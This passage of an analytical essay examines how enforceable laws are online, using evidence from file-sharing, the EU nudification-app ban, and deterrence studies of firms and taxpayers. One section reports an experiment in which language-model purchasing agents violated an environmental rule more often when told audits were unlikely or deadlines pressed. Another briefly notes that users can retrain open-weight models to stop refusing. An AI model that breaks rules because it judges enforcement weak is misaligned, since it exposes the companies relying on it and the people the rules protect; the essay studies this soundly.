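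An intermediary can solve several of the five problems together. A card company has a name, an office and a bank account in the country, so the authorities can identify and reach it. One order to stop payments to an illegal site affects all the site's customers, so the cost of enforcement per violator is small. Tax authorities similarly require employers to report wages. Using an intermediary works only if it can recognise the violation, and users can still get around it, though Goldsmith and Wu thought that most would not bother.

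They also described a business that tried to do without cooperative intermediaries. In 1999 it offered Sealand, an old tower in the North Sea six miles off the British coast, as a haven for companies that wanted to keep their data out of governments' reach. It failed, partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there.

Locating users had become easier too. By 2006 commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99% accuracy, though they still had trouble with AOL customers and a determined user could still evade them. Advertisers, card companies and sports broadcasters wanted this technology for their own purposes. A rule that was only 70% enforceable in 2000 could therefore be much more enforceable six years later without any effort by a regulator.

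Kerr agreed that states can often enforce their laws online but thought that Goldsmith and Wu had picked favourable examples. Many involved large companies, which are easy to find and can pay. Kerr proposed four factors that affect whether a law will work online: whom it regulates, how much compliance it needs to achieve its purpose, who is ahead in the technological arms race, and whether the necessary enforcement is affordable and politically possible. Copyright law can succeed with modest compliance, because record companies only need to sell enough music to keep producing it, whereas Chinese censorship fails if millions of people get around it.

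### Laws that stayed weakly enforced

Kerr also listed nine failures to counter the book's nine examples. In 2000 the "Love Bug", a virus from the Philippines, caused billions of dollars in damage. Prosecutors never charged its author because the Philippines had no computer crime law and could not extradite someone for an act it did not treat as a crime. The authorities knew who had sent the virus, so the problem was purely one of legal reach, and a new Philippine law could remove it for later cases.

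The United States passed the CAN-SPAM Act, a law against abusive commercial e-mail, in 2003. Kerr reports that about two-thirds of all e-mail was still unsolicited commercial mail in 2006. Some of that mail was legal, because the Act allows unsolicited commercial e-mail if the sender is honest about its origin and lets recipients opt out. The figure therefore measures volume rather than violations, but it does show that the law had not stopped spam. Everybody could see the spam, but its senders were often hard to identify.

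Online gambling gives a better idea of compliance, because Kerr describes it as illegal in every American state at the time. Millions of Americans gambled online anyway, and about 2,000 sites earned roughly $6 billion from it. If Kerr's description of the law is right, all of that revenue came from violations. The figure indicates the scale of non-compliance but not the rate, because it doesn't show how many people the ban deterred. States could have traced many gamblers through their payment records, but taking millions of them to court would have cost far more than any state was likely to spend. States therefore chose not to enforce the ban against individual players because of the cost. They also had trouble reaching sites that operated from abroad.

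### File-sharing after threats of prosecution

In the late 1990s millions of people began exchanging copyrighted music through file-sharing networks. The American recording industry first sued the companies behind the networks and then, from 2003, thousands of individual users. The threat of lawsuits alone may have reduced file-sharing immediately. InternetNews' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that visitors to the file-sharing services Morpheus and iMesh fell by 15% and 16% respectively in the week ending July 6. But that week included the Independence Day holiday, which could account for part of the fall.

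Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, followed the same people for longer. They tracked 2,056 users of Kazaa, another file-sharing network, in 2003 and 2004, chosen from 6,000 of its most active users. People shared fewer files after the legal threats, and heavy sharers responded differently from lighter ones. Yet a substantial selection of music remained available, because one person who keeps sharing a song can supply everybody else. The threats therefore changed people's conduct without achieving much of what the industry wanted. Copyright owners would have needed nearly complete compliance to make the music disappear from the network.

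Sweden is a better test of whether expectations matter, because neighbouring countries provide a comparison. In April 2009 a new law made it easier for copyright owners to identify suspected file-sharers by letting them request the personal details behind an internet address. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared changes in Sweden with those in Norway and Finland over the same period. In the first six months, the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36%. Total traffic is only an indirect measure of file-sharing, but the rise in sales also suggests that file-sharing fell.

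TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) reports that internet traffic began to fall on the day the law took effect. Nobody could have been punished under the law by then, so people must have been reacting to what they expected. This supports the claim that expectations affect compliance, at least for individuals and in the short run.

After six months the effect had almost disappeared. TorrentFreak notes that only the gain in digital music sales lasted, while traffic and sales of physical music returned to normal. Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement is the likely reason. Court cases were few and slow, and only a handful of file-sharers were convicted in the first few years. If so, people first overestimated the risk and then learned how low it was.

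But TorrentFreak also reports that hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get around the law, and they may have gone back to file-sharing because they had found ways to hide their identity. Traffic and sales figures don't show how many of those who returned were hiding, since a hidden download uses as much capacity as an open one and replaces the same purchase. If most shared openly, the lack of prosecutions is the better explanation for their return, and a series of convictions might have restored the law's effect. If most were hiding, convictions would have frightened only the rest. People who hid presumably still thought the law posed some risk, so the belief that nobody would enforce it can't explain their return. Each explanation probably holds for some people.

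The timing is weak evidence that the Swedes who concluded that little would happen to them were mostly right, and that their expectation was not self-fulfilling. Court cases were already few and slow in the first months, when file-sharing was at its lowest. If the main problem had been too many violators for the courts to handle, each remaining violator should have faced the most risk then. But a 16% fall in traffic may have been far too small to relieve the courts, so a much larger fall could have had a different result.

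### AI models that anyone can download

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Others publish them, and anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without the developer's knowledge. Users can also alter the model, for example by training it further until it no longer refuses certain requests.

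Rules on the release itself are easy to enforce. A developer that wants people to use its model has to announce it, usually under its own name. A regulator can download the weights and test them without asking permission, which it cannot do with a model that stays on the developer's servers. The main obstacle is reaching a developer that has no staff, assets or customers in the regulator's territory. Some people also publish altered versions under false names, which makes them harder to identify.

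Once many people have copies of the model, a regulator can order the developer to withdraw it, but the order will not delete those copies. As with music on Kazaa, one remaining copy can supply everybody who wants one. A rule that depends on nobody having the model is close to unenforceable after the release. Rules about what the developer must do before the release, such as testing or documenting the model, are not affected.

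### The EU ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans them, along with AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it called it an "outright ban" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

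The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the version of the ban that negotiators provisionally agreed in May. That version prohibits putting an AI system on the EU market if the system is intended to make such images or lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The ban also applies to deployers, but it mainly regulates supply, and the obstacles to enforcing it vary with the supplier.

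| Who | What an authority could enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Company that releases a model or app | Safety measures before release, and withdrawal from sale | Reach, if the company has no presence in the EU |
| Website that hosts model files | Removal of a particular file | Copies on other sites |
| App store | Removal of an app | Apps that disguise their purpose, or that run on an ordinary website |
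| Business that uses the system | An end to the use, and a fine | Cost, if there are many small operators |
| Person who runs a model privately | Almost nothing, unless the images come to light | Visibility |

The clearest cases are companies that advertise nudification to customers in the EU, because their advertisements prove the purpose. If they operate from abroad under a false name, an authority may be unable to fine them, but it can turn to the app stores and payment companies they depend on. One app store decision can remove dozens of apps, so small operators would not be protected by their numbers, as the violators in the 100-firm example are. The ban as agreed in May targets those who market or deploy these systems. Whether an authority can compel a store or file host to act, or only ask, therefore depends on whether the law counts them as putting the system on the market and on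 other EU rules for online platforms.

The ban is harder to apply to general-purpose image models. Their developers do not intend them for nudification, so the question is whether the developers took reasonable safety measures. A company that publishes its model's weights could argue that determined users can remove any safeguard, much as Yahoo argued that no filter would stop every French visitor. The French court asked its experts how many visitors a filter would stop, and an authority could similarly ask how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard and whether a better one was available. The company might also argue that the ban applies to finished AI systems and that it released only a model. Until an authority or a court decides these questions, developers cannot know what the ban requires of them. Doubts about proof may weaken the expected sanction more than any shortage of staff.

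Someone who runs an altered model on a home computer leaves no record with a developer, host or payment company, so authorities cannot check whether that person has kept the safeguards on, deleted a model that its developer withdrew, or made a prohibited image. They may also lack the power to check, since the AI Act's deployer duties do not cover purely personal use. Criminal laws may still apply, especially to sexual images of children, and police can enforce them if the person shares the image, a victim finds out, or officers search the computer for another reason. Otherwise, a private user can correctly expect no enforcement, even if every company in the EU obeys the ban.

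How much this weakens the ban depends on its purpose. If the ban is meant to ensure that nobody can make such images, it has already failed, because suitable models are on private computers, but it can still do a lot to reduce the number of victims. A teenager who can install an app in a minute may never learn to set up and alter a model at home. Whether the app store carries the app matters more for such people than the chance of a fine.

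## Whether the fear of sanctions changes what firms do

Sweden's file-sharers cut back as soon as a new law made punishment look more likely, before anyone could have punished them. But they were private individuals, and most AI rules apply to companies. Evidence from firms is therefore needed for the first step of the claim, that those who expect weak enforcement comply less.

In the standard model, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a person or firm breaks a rule when the gain from doing so exceeds the expected sanction. In the model's simplest form, the expected sanction is the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine, so a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $1 million fine. A government would then do best to set very large fines and save money on detection.

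Research on crime doesn't support that advice. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a criminologist's review for economists, found that a stronger police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of another 2013 essay by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. NSI's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), an overview, also ranks certainty first, followed by the speed of punishment and then its severity. One explanation, from a later book chapter also called *Deterrence*, is that getting caught has informal consequences such as other people's censure. An offender may face those however short the sentence is.

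Nagin's review covers individuals and mostly street crime. Its findings may not apply to firms, because police don't patrol a company's hiring software and a company can't be sent to prison. If the finding about certainty does carry over, the high maximum fines in the EU AI Act will achieve little while firms doubt that anyone will detect a violation.

### Fines at American paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so regulators learned of most violations. But a mill could not know whether the regulator would fine it. The data contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

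One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this was general deterrence, the effect of sanctioning one party on others. Mills that had only seen a neighbour fined responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The reduction fell to about 27% in the second year. Formal orders and notices that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine. The size of a fine mattered less than whether one was imposed, since a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1%.

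In an average month, a little over 2% of the mills were in violation, and a two-thirds reduction would bring that below 1%. The result therefore concerns lapses in an industry that mostly complied with the law.

Regulators impose fines after a bad spell, but the later fall in violations was probably not just the end of that spell. Shimshack and Ward report that fines came on average more than five months after the violation, while the unexplained ups and downs in a mill's record faded within four. A regulator that starts issuing fines may also get tougher in ways that no database records, such as angry telephone calls, and this is harder to rule out. The effect of a wider campaign would then be attributed to the fine, though the mills would still have been responding to enforcement.

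Other American studies found smaller or less clear effects. Gray and Scholz, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, used data on 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and predicted that a 10% increase in safety inspections with penalties would reduce workplace accidents by 2%. Accidents measure compliance less precisely than violations do, because they also happen at plants that follow every rule.

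*Certainty of Punishment* covers manufacturing facilities with federal water-discharge permits between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was strong, raising either the certainty or the severity of punishment reduced pollution, and certainty had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either could be counterproductive. A new AI regulator's first few fines might therefore achieve nothing or make compliance worse. This finding is hard to reconcile with the evidence from paper mills, where fines were rare and a single one had a large effect.

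### What managers remember and believe

Shimshack and Ward inferred that mills watch what happens to their neighbours. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested this by asking companies directly. They selected eight severe penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and regions. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall a fine against some other company, and 63% said that news of such a penalty had at some point led them to act. Most of those who had acted had reviewed their compliance programmes, and about a third of all the firms surveyed had installed new equipment.

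So far this fits Becker's model. But managers who thought detection and a fine were likely were no more likely to have acted than those who thought them unlikely. The managers who had acted were the ones who could describe particular cases. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most of these firms already meant to comply. News of a penalty reminded them to check that they still did, and reassured them that competitors who cheated would not get away with it.

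To illustrate the second effect, they cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% got caught. These percentages are his impression rather than measurements, but they suggest another way the claim's first step could be true. A firm that never estimates its own risk might still stop complying once it sees competitors cheating freely, because it no longer wants to bear compliance costs that they avoid.

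The survey could have missed some ordinary fear. Managers reported whether their firm had ever acted, but only what they themselves believed at the time of the call, so a firm that had been afraid ten years earlier but no longer was would look like one that had never been afraid. The questions about risk also concerned an imaginary violator, not the manager's own plant. Thornton and colleagues add that American environmental enforcement was by then over 25 years old, and that penalties may matter more when a regulatory programme is young, as AI regulation is now.

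The most direct test of Becker's model on organisations went badly for the model. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes after inspectors had rated each home against 31 new federal standards. They chose nursing homes because the conditions favoured the model. The average home had about 40 employees, and its director of nursing controlled all of them, so a director who feared a sanction could do something about it. Each director estimated the chance that the authorities would discover serious breaches, the chance that they would then impose each of five sanctions, and how severe each sanction would be. Braithwaite and Makkai combined the answers as Becker's model requires:

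Total expected sanction = the sum, over all five sanctions, of chance of detection × chance of the sanction × severity

This total had practically no correlation with the inspectors' ratings (−0.01). The only belief that predicted compliance with any consistency was the perceived chance that the state government, which kept some powers alongside the federal one, would detect breaches. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between homes, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included all the sanctions together.

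Braithwaite and Makkai then tested the model separately on homes run for profit, directors who owned their homes, unemotional directors, and directors who had little faith in the standards, but it did no better in any of these groups. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) used data collected over time from the same homes. According to *Procedural Justice* (1996), the model again lacked general explanatory power.

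The nursing-home study has two limitations as evidence about unenforced rules. On average, the directors put the chance of federal detection at 76%, so most of them expected the authorities to find out. The worry about AI rules concerns firms that expect nobody to look, and at most a minority of the directors expected that. Some directors also told the interviewers that they were only guessing, and multiplying three guesses gives a very noisy number, which can hide a modest effect.

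### Why the results differ

The paper-mill study compared the same states before and after a fine and did not measure beliefs. The nursing-home study compared the beliefs of different people at roughly the same stage of a new programme. Both results could occur if managers react to a neighbour's fine but cannot express their fear as a percentage.

A fine may work mainly as a reminder, changing conduct without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. In that case, the evidence from the mills would show that enforcement affects compliance, but not that expectations do. For an expectation of unenforceability to be self-fulfilling, firms' beliefs have to lower compliance before enforcement has weakened. The evidence from the Swedish file-sharers still supports an effect of beliefs on compliance better than any of the corporate studies does.

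When managers know the size and likelihood of a fine, they seem to take both into account. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented environmental managers at American businesses with scenarios that varied the two. The managers were equally sensitive to each, as the simple version of Becker's model predicts. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and in practice managers rarely know how likely a fine is.

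Firm size also matters, but its effect is not consistent. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants and found that deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. Yet in the telephone survey by Thornton and colleagues, firms with 100 or more employees were more likely to have acted after a penalty against someone else. Perhaps small firms worry but lack the staff to review their procedures when they hear such news. The effect of size may also depend on the kind of enforcement. In *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 paper mills, plants that belonged to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

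Studies also differ in whether they test one measure or several together. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations also had a significant effect. Schell-Busey and colleagues related their recommendations to responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves to penalties if a firm will not cooperate. If a combination works, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from fear of the penalties.

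The studies may be too few or too varied to reveal an effect of punitive sanctions alone, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there is none. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praised the review's diligence but considered the available studies limited for most of its tests. The research organisation 3ie rates confidence in the review as low. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) announced an update, which 3ie lists as ongoing.

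### Reasons to comply other than sanctions

Thornton and colleagues cite research in which firms complied much more often than their small risk of punishment would predict. Such compliance also affects firms that do care about fines. In the earlier example of 100 firms, 34 firms complying for reasons other than fines were enough to remove the low-compliance equilibrium. These reasons weaken the claim only to the extent that firms still act on them when the regulator is weak and most competitors are violating the rules.

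Pressure from customers' contracts probably holds up best when firms expect a law to go unenforced. A bank that buys hiring software can refuse to pay until it sees an audit, and it has to check only its own suppliers, however many other firms break the law. But some customers ask for an audit only because a law requires one. If their lawyers decide the law won't be enforced, they may drop the clause from the next contract.

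Civil liability weakens the claim's second step more than its first. Each violation can give another person a reason to sue, so the number of cases can grow with the number of violations and isn't limited by a regulator's staff. This works only if victims know what happened to them. Under New York's hiring law, liability may even discourage compliance, because publishing the audit can invite a lawsuit.

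Concern for reputation can lead firms to do much more than the law requires. Gunningham and colleagues found that most reputation-sensitive chemical companies chose to do so. Companies that the public has never heard of have less to lose. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham's study of the trucking industry, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009), reached the conclusion stated in its title. An employer that uses unaudited software also hardly stands out if most employers do the same, so concern for reputation may weaken just when the regulator most needs it.

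Professional norms are the clearest challenge to the first step, because someone who complies out of duty need not have any view about enforcement. Thornton and colleagues mention a study in which house builders ranked the duty to follow building codes well above the fear of fines. Companies often leave environmental compliance to engineers, nursing homes leave care to nurses, and both professions have their own standards. The people who check hiring software for bias have had much less time to develop such standards.

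Firms that comply to keep a licence are still afraid of a sanction, but they fear it much more than most fines. The typical nursing-home director rated losing the home's licence as 16 times as severe as a conviction with a $2,000 fine. Where the licensing authority is separate from the overloaded AI regulator, as when a banking supervisor objects to a bank's unlawful use of AI, this fear weakens the claim that expectations of unenforceability become self-fulfilling. Most businesses that use AI don't need such a licence.

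### AI agents that know the odds

Some companies now let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, choose suppliers or place orders. How an agent responds to information about enforcement can therefore affect whether the company complies. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve language models respond to such information. Each model played a purchasing assistant at an invented company and chose one of five vendors of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and its strictest wording required a vendor with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved $2,400.

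Okamoto and colleagues varied how they described the likelihood of enforcement to the agent. The agent saw only this description, which was in words, and the fine. The expected fines below use probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, which the researchers assigned to the descriptions for their analysis.

| Chance of an audit, as the agent read it | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| No information | None mentioned | Not applicable |
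| "Unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | $480 |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | $5,760 |

Ten of the twelve models complied every time when the wording was strict and no fine was mentioned. Adding a small, unlikely fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, though five models stayed at 100%. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. With a vaguer wording, which said only that a regulation covered such purchases, the small fine reduced compliance in half the models. Kimi K2.5's compliance fell from 93% to 40% and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60% to 8%.

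Okamoto and colleagues call this a paradox, because even a small fine ought to deter more than no fine. They compare it to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. A simpler reading is that the agents complied less once they expected weak enforcement, as the claim's first step predicts. An agent that knows nothing about enforcement may assume that breaking the law is risky, then learn from the note that the risk is low.

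News about other companies also affected compliance. Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% when it read that another company had paid a fine. News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect, statistically significant in only two models. Pressure from inside the company could outweigh these effects. With the vaguer wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

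If a company uses such agents, a lawyer's remark that enforcement is unlikely could end up in an agent's instructions and change thousands of purchases without any manager deciding to break the law. If many companies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

The experiments can't show how firms behave. The agents had no money to lose, no reputation and no legal department, and the researchers told them the risk, so they did not have to judge it themselves. Each combination of model and conditions had at most 25 usable trials, so small differences mean little. All the main results come from one kind of purchase under one environmental rule. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, a type companies often choose because it is cheap and easy to adapt. The twelve responded so differently that we can't assume any other model would respond in the same way.

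## How firms and taxpayers judge the chance of being caught

The AI agents that bought printer toner could read their chance of an audit in a note, but a firm has to estimate its chance from what it sees. In most years it sees no letter, inspector or fine. The third step of the claim is that firms take this as a sign of weak enforcement and lower their estimate of the chance of being caught. A model can show when that would be reasonable, but it is harder to find out whether people actually do it. The best evidence comes from taxation, where economists have asked firms how likely they think an audit is and compared the answers with the real audit rate.

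### What a missed audit tells a firm

A firm that hasn't been audited for years may conclude that the inspector doesn't care or that it lacks the capacity to audit. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, by the economist Georgy Lukyanov, models the second possibility with one firm and one inspector who interact over many periods. The inspector is either constrained, auditing at a low rate it can't change, or functioning, choosing between low and high effort. High effort makes an audit more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The firm doesn't know which kind of inspector it faces, and the inspector doesn't know whether the firm would comply regardless of the risk of being caught.

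Even a functioning inspector that makes little effort audits more often than a constrained one. Each missed audit is therefore evidence that the inspector is constrained, but it reveals nothing about the firm, because the firm was not inspected. A clean audit, one that finds no violation, shows that the inspector was able to carry out an audit. It also makes the inspector more confident that the firm complies, though not certain, since audits sometimes overlook violations. If an audit finds a violation, the relationship ends, as it would if the firm lost a contract or a licence.

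After enough missed audits, the firm is so sure the inspector is constrained that it starts to violate. A functioning inspector then has a strong incentive to try hard, because it will probably find something. But the firm can't observe effort, only whether an audit takes place, and with every further miss it lowers its estimate of the chance that the inspector is functioning. The firm can therefore keep violating even though a functioning inspector is no weaker than it was at the start and is trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

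The firm's low expectation of being audited is not self-fulfilling under the counterfactual test. A constrained inspector would audit just as rarely whatever the firm believed, so the belief is accurate. A functioning inspector audits more often than the firm expects, and acting on the belief gives the inspector a reason to audit even more. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out the crowding that could make such a belief self-fulfilling.

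### How fast a firm should change its mind

A simplified version, with invented numbers and no choice of effort, shows how quickly silence should lower a firm's estimate. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that its inspector is constrained and audits in 5% of periods, and a 70% chance that the inspector is functioning and audits in 30% of them. The expected audit rate is:

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 30% = 22.5%

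Now five periods pass without an audit. The probability of this is 0.95⁵, or 77%, if the inspector is constrained, and 0.70⁵, or 17%, if it is functioning. The firm multiplies these by its original probabilities for the two types, 30% and 70%, which gives 0.232 and 0.118. It now puts the chance that the inspector is constrained at 0.232 ÷ (0.232 + 0.118), or 66%, and expects an audit rate of 13.4%.

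| What the firm has seen | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 22.5% |
| One silent period | 37% | 20.8% |
| Five silent periods | 66% | 13.4% |
| Ten silent periods | 90% | 7.5% |
| Five silent periods, then an audit | 25% | 23.8% |
| Ten silent periods, then an audit | 60% | 14.9% |

In any given period, a functioning inspector is six times as likely as a constrained one to carry out an audit, but a constrained inspector is only about 1.4 times as likely to go without one. One audit therefore offsets the evidence from about six periods without an audit. Audits are much more informative than their absence, at least while both kinds of inspector audit fairly rarely.

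In the earlier example of 100 firms, complying was cheaper only if the risk of a fine was at least 15%. If every audit of a violator leads to a fine, a firm with the same costs would comply through four periods without an audit and start violating after the fifth. An audit at that point would bring it back into compliance. But after ten periods without an audit, even an audit and a fine would raise its estimate of the risk to only 14.9%, and it would go on violating. About 17% of firms with a functioning inspector would, by chance, go five periods in a row without an audit, underestimate the risk, and start violating.

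A regulator can slow this loss of confidence without doing more audits on average. Suppose it raises the constrained inspector's rate from 5% to 10% and lowers the functioning inspector's rate from 30% to about 28%, which keeps the initial expected rate at 22.5%. After ten silent periods, the firm would expect a rate of 13.6% instead of 7.5%. Lukyanov proves more generally that, if the average stays the same, a higher minimum rate keeps the expected rate higher after any run of silence, as long as a functioning inspector makes a high effort throughout.

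### Limits of the capacity-trap theorem

The simplified firm looks only one period ahead. In Lukyanov's model, a firm that is caught also loses all future chances to profit from violating, so a patient firm may comply even when a violation would be profitable today. The theorem covers patient firms, but the run of missed audits it requires can be very long. In one numerical example, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one 20% or 80%, depending on effort, and the firm at first thinks the two kinds are equally likely. If the firm values a dollar in the next period at 50 cents today, 61 missed audits in a row are enough to guarantee the trap. At 90 cents it takes 575, and at 99 cents 9,892. If a period is a month, 575 missed audits take almost 48 years.

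These numbers show how much silence the proof requires. They don't predict when a firm will give up, which could be much earlier. The theorem also doesn't establish that firms are likely to end up in the trap. A few clean audits can move the firm's and the inspector's beliefs outside the range the proof covers, and the model doesn't settle what happens then.

The firm also has to know when audits take place, including those that find nothing. It knows about its own audits, but it usually hears about other firms' audits only when somebody pays a fine. A regulator that checks 200 companies, finds them all in order and announces nothing will look inactive to everyone else.

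In the model, a clean audit always improves the firm's opinion of the inspector, because the firm already knows how good audits are at finding violations. Real taxpayers may not know how good audits are. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, ran a laboratory experiment that varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Effective audits raised compliance afterwards, and ineffective ones lowered it. An employer whose biased hiring software passes an inspection might learn that inspectors don't know what to look for.

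### Letters to taxpayers in Minnesota

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and that it might also examine earlier years if it found irregularities. The department's report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996), compared these taxpayers with about 3,400 similar ones who received no letter.

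Among people with incomes of up to $100,000, those who received the letter increased their reported income by $1,131 more than the comparison group and their state tax by $87 more, or about 6%. The sample deliberately overrepresented low-income and self-employed people. After adjusting for this, the tax increase was only $41, which could have been due to chance. A more sensitive measure, the balance taxpayers still owed when they filed, rose by $51, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

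*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found that most of the response came from people who could hide income. Those with business or farm income who paid their tax in quarterly instalments paid $186 more, an increase of almost 10%, while everyone else paid $36 more. There was no statistically significant effect on people without business or farm income. An audit is little threat to employees whose employers have already reported their wages.

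People with incomes above $100,000 did not respond in this way. Coleman describes their reaction as mixed, with little net effect on tax. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier working paper by the same three economists, found that the income this group reported fell sharply compared with that of similar people who got no letter. It suggests that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If so, someone who knows an audit is coming might report a low figure as an opening offer. Large companies with good lawyers could respond similarly to a letter from an AI regulator.

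The department also tested a letter telling about 20,000 taxpayers that many Minnesotans wrongly think others routinely cheat, and that people who file returns voluntarily pay 93% of the income tax they owe. Coleman found that the letter modestly increased reported income and tax, which would suggest that people comply partly because they think others do. But later researchers count the published analysis of these letters among the studies in which moral appeals did not work, so the result is weak evidence.

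The audit letter may be weaker evidence for the first step of the claim than it looks. It came from outside, reached people at random and raised compliance, but nobody asked the recipients what they believed. The obvious explanation is that they thought they were more likely to be caught, and an experiment in Uruguay shows that this may be wrong.

### What firms in Uruguay believed

For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2019), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in August 2015. The firms had been paying taxes for 15 years on average. The main outcome was how much value-added tax (VAT) they paid. Uruguay had no automatic way to check VAT payments against invoices, so the authority relied heavily on audits.

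Every firm received a letter, so simply hearing from the authority can't explain differences between them. Some letters contained only general information. The main version added the chance that the authority would audit the firm's current tax returns within three years, along with the usual penalty for evasion. To vary these figures truthfully, Bergolo and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 similar firms for each recipient and reported how many of those the authority had audited. The reported chance averaged 11.7%, but because the samples were random, very similar firms could receive figures as far apart as 2% and 25%.

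Over the next 12 months, firms that had read the audit figures paid about 7% more VAT than those that had received the general letter. This was a substantial reduction in evasion, since by one estimate Uruguayan firms evaded 26% of the VAT they owed. In the second year the effect was half as large and could have been due to chance.

In a survey nine months after the letters went out, firms that had received no audit information put the chance of an audit at 40.7% on average, about three and a half times the real figure. Firms that had received the information put it at 35.2%. The letters led firms to pay more tax even though they lowered firms' estimates of the chance of an audit.

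The probability in the letter made no measurable difference either. VAT payments fell by an estimated 0.06% for each additional percentage point, with a margin of error from about a 0.5% fall to a 0.4% rise. Bergolo and colleagues calculated that payments should have risen by about 4.5% per point under the standard economic model of tax evasion, which is an application of Becker's model. The result would have been incompatible with that prediction even if firms had adjusted their beliefs by only a tenth of the difference between letters.

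In a separate test, the authority told half of about 4,000 firms it considered high-risk that they had a 25% chance of being audited in the following year, and told the other half that they had a 50% chance. It committed itself to auditing at those rates. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the higher probability had no real effect, but this is less convincing because their best estimate implies that firms in the 50% group paid about 5% more VAT. That is almost as large as the main letter's effect, though the difference could easily be chance. According to a note in their paper, a Danish experiment with even higher stated probabilities found a negligible difference, but among people whose employers reported their wages.

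Bergolo and colleagues think the letters worked because the thought of an audit frightens owners of small firms into paying, and that the exact probability hardly matters. They considered whether the letters only reminded firms that audits exist, but thought a reminder would wear off faster than the letters' effect did and would work better if it mentioned a high probability. They concede that firms may expect fewer audits because they have started to pay more tax. The lower estimates in the survey would then be partly a result of compliance, and would contradict the standard model less.

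The survey has weaknesses too. Only about a quarter of the invited firms responded, and the comparison between those with and without audit information rests on 502 answers. Of the firms without it, 42% put the chance of an audit at exactly 50%, an answer people often give when they have no idea. But the average was still 34.1% excluding those answers, and firms that felt very sure of their estimate gave a higher one, 45.7%. The same firms estimated the penalty at 30.5% of the unpaid tax, close to the real average of 30.6%. They seem to have known the penalties, which are published, but overestimated the chance of an audit, which the authority keeps secret.

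### Whether silence lowers expectations

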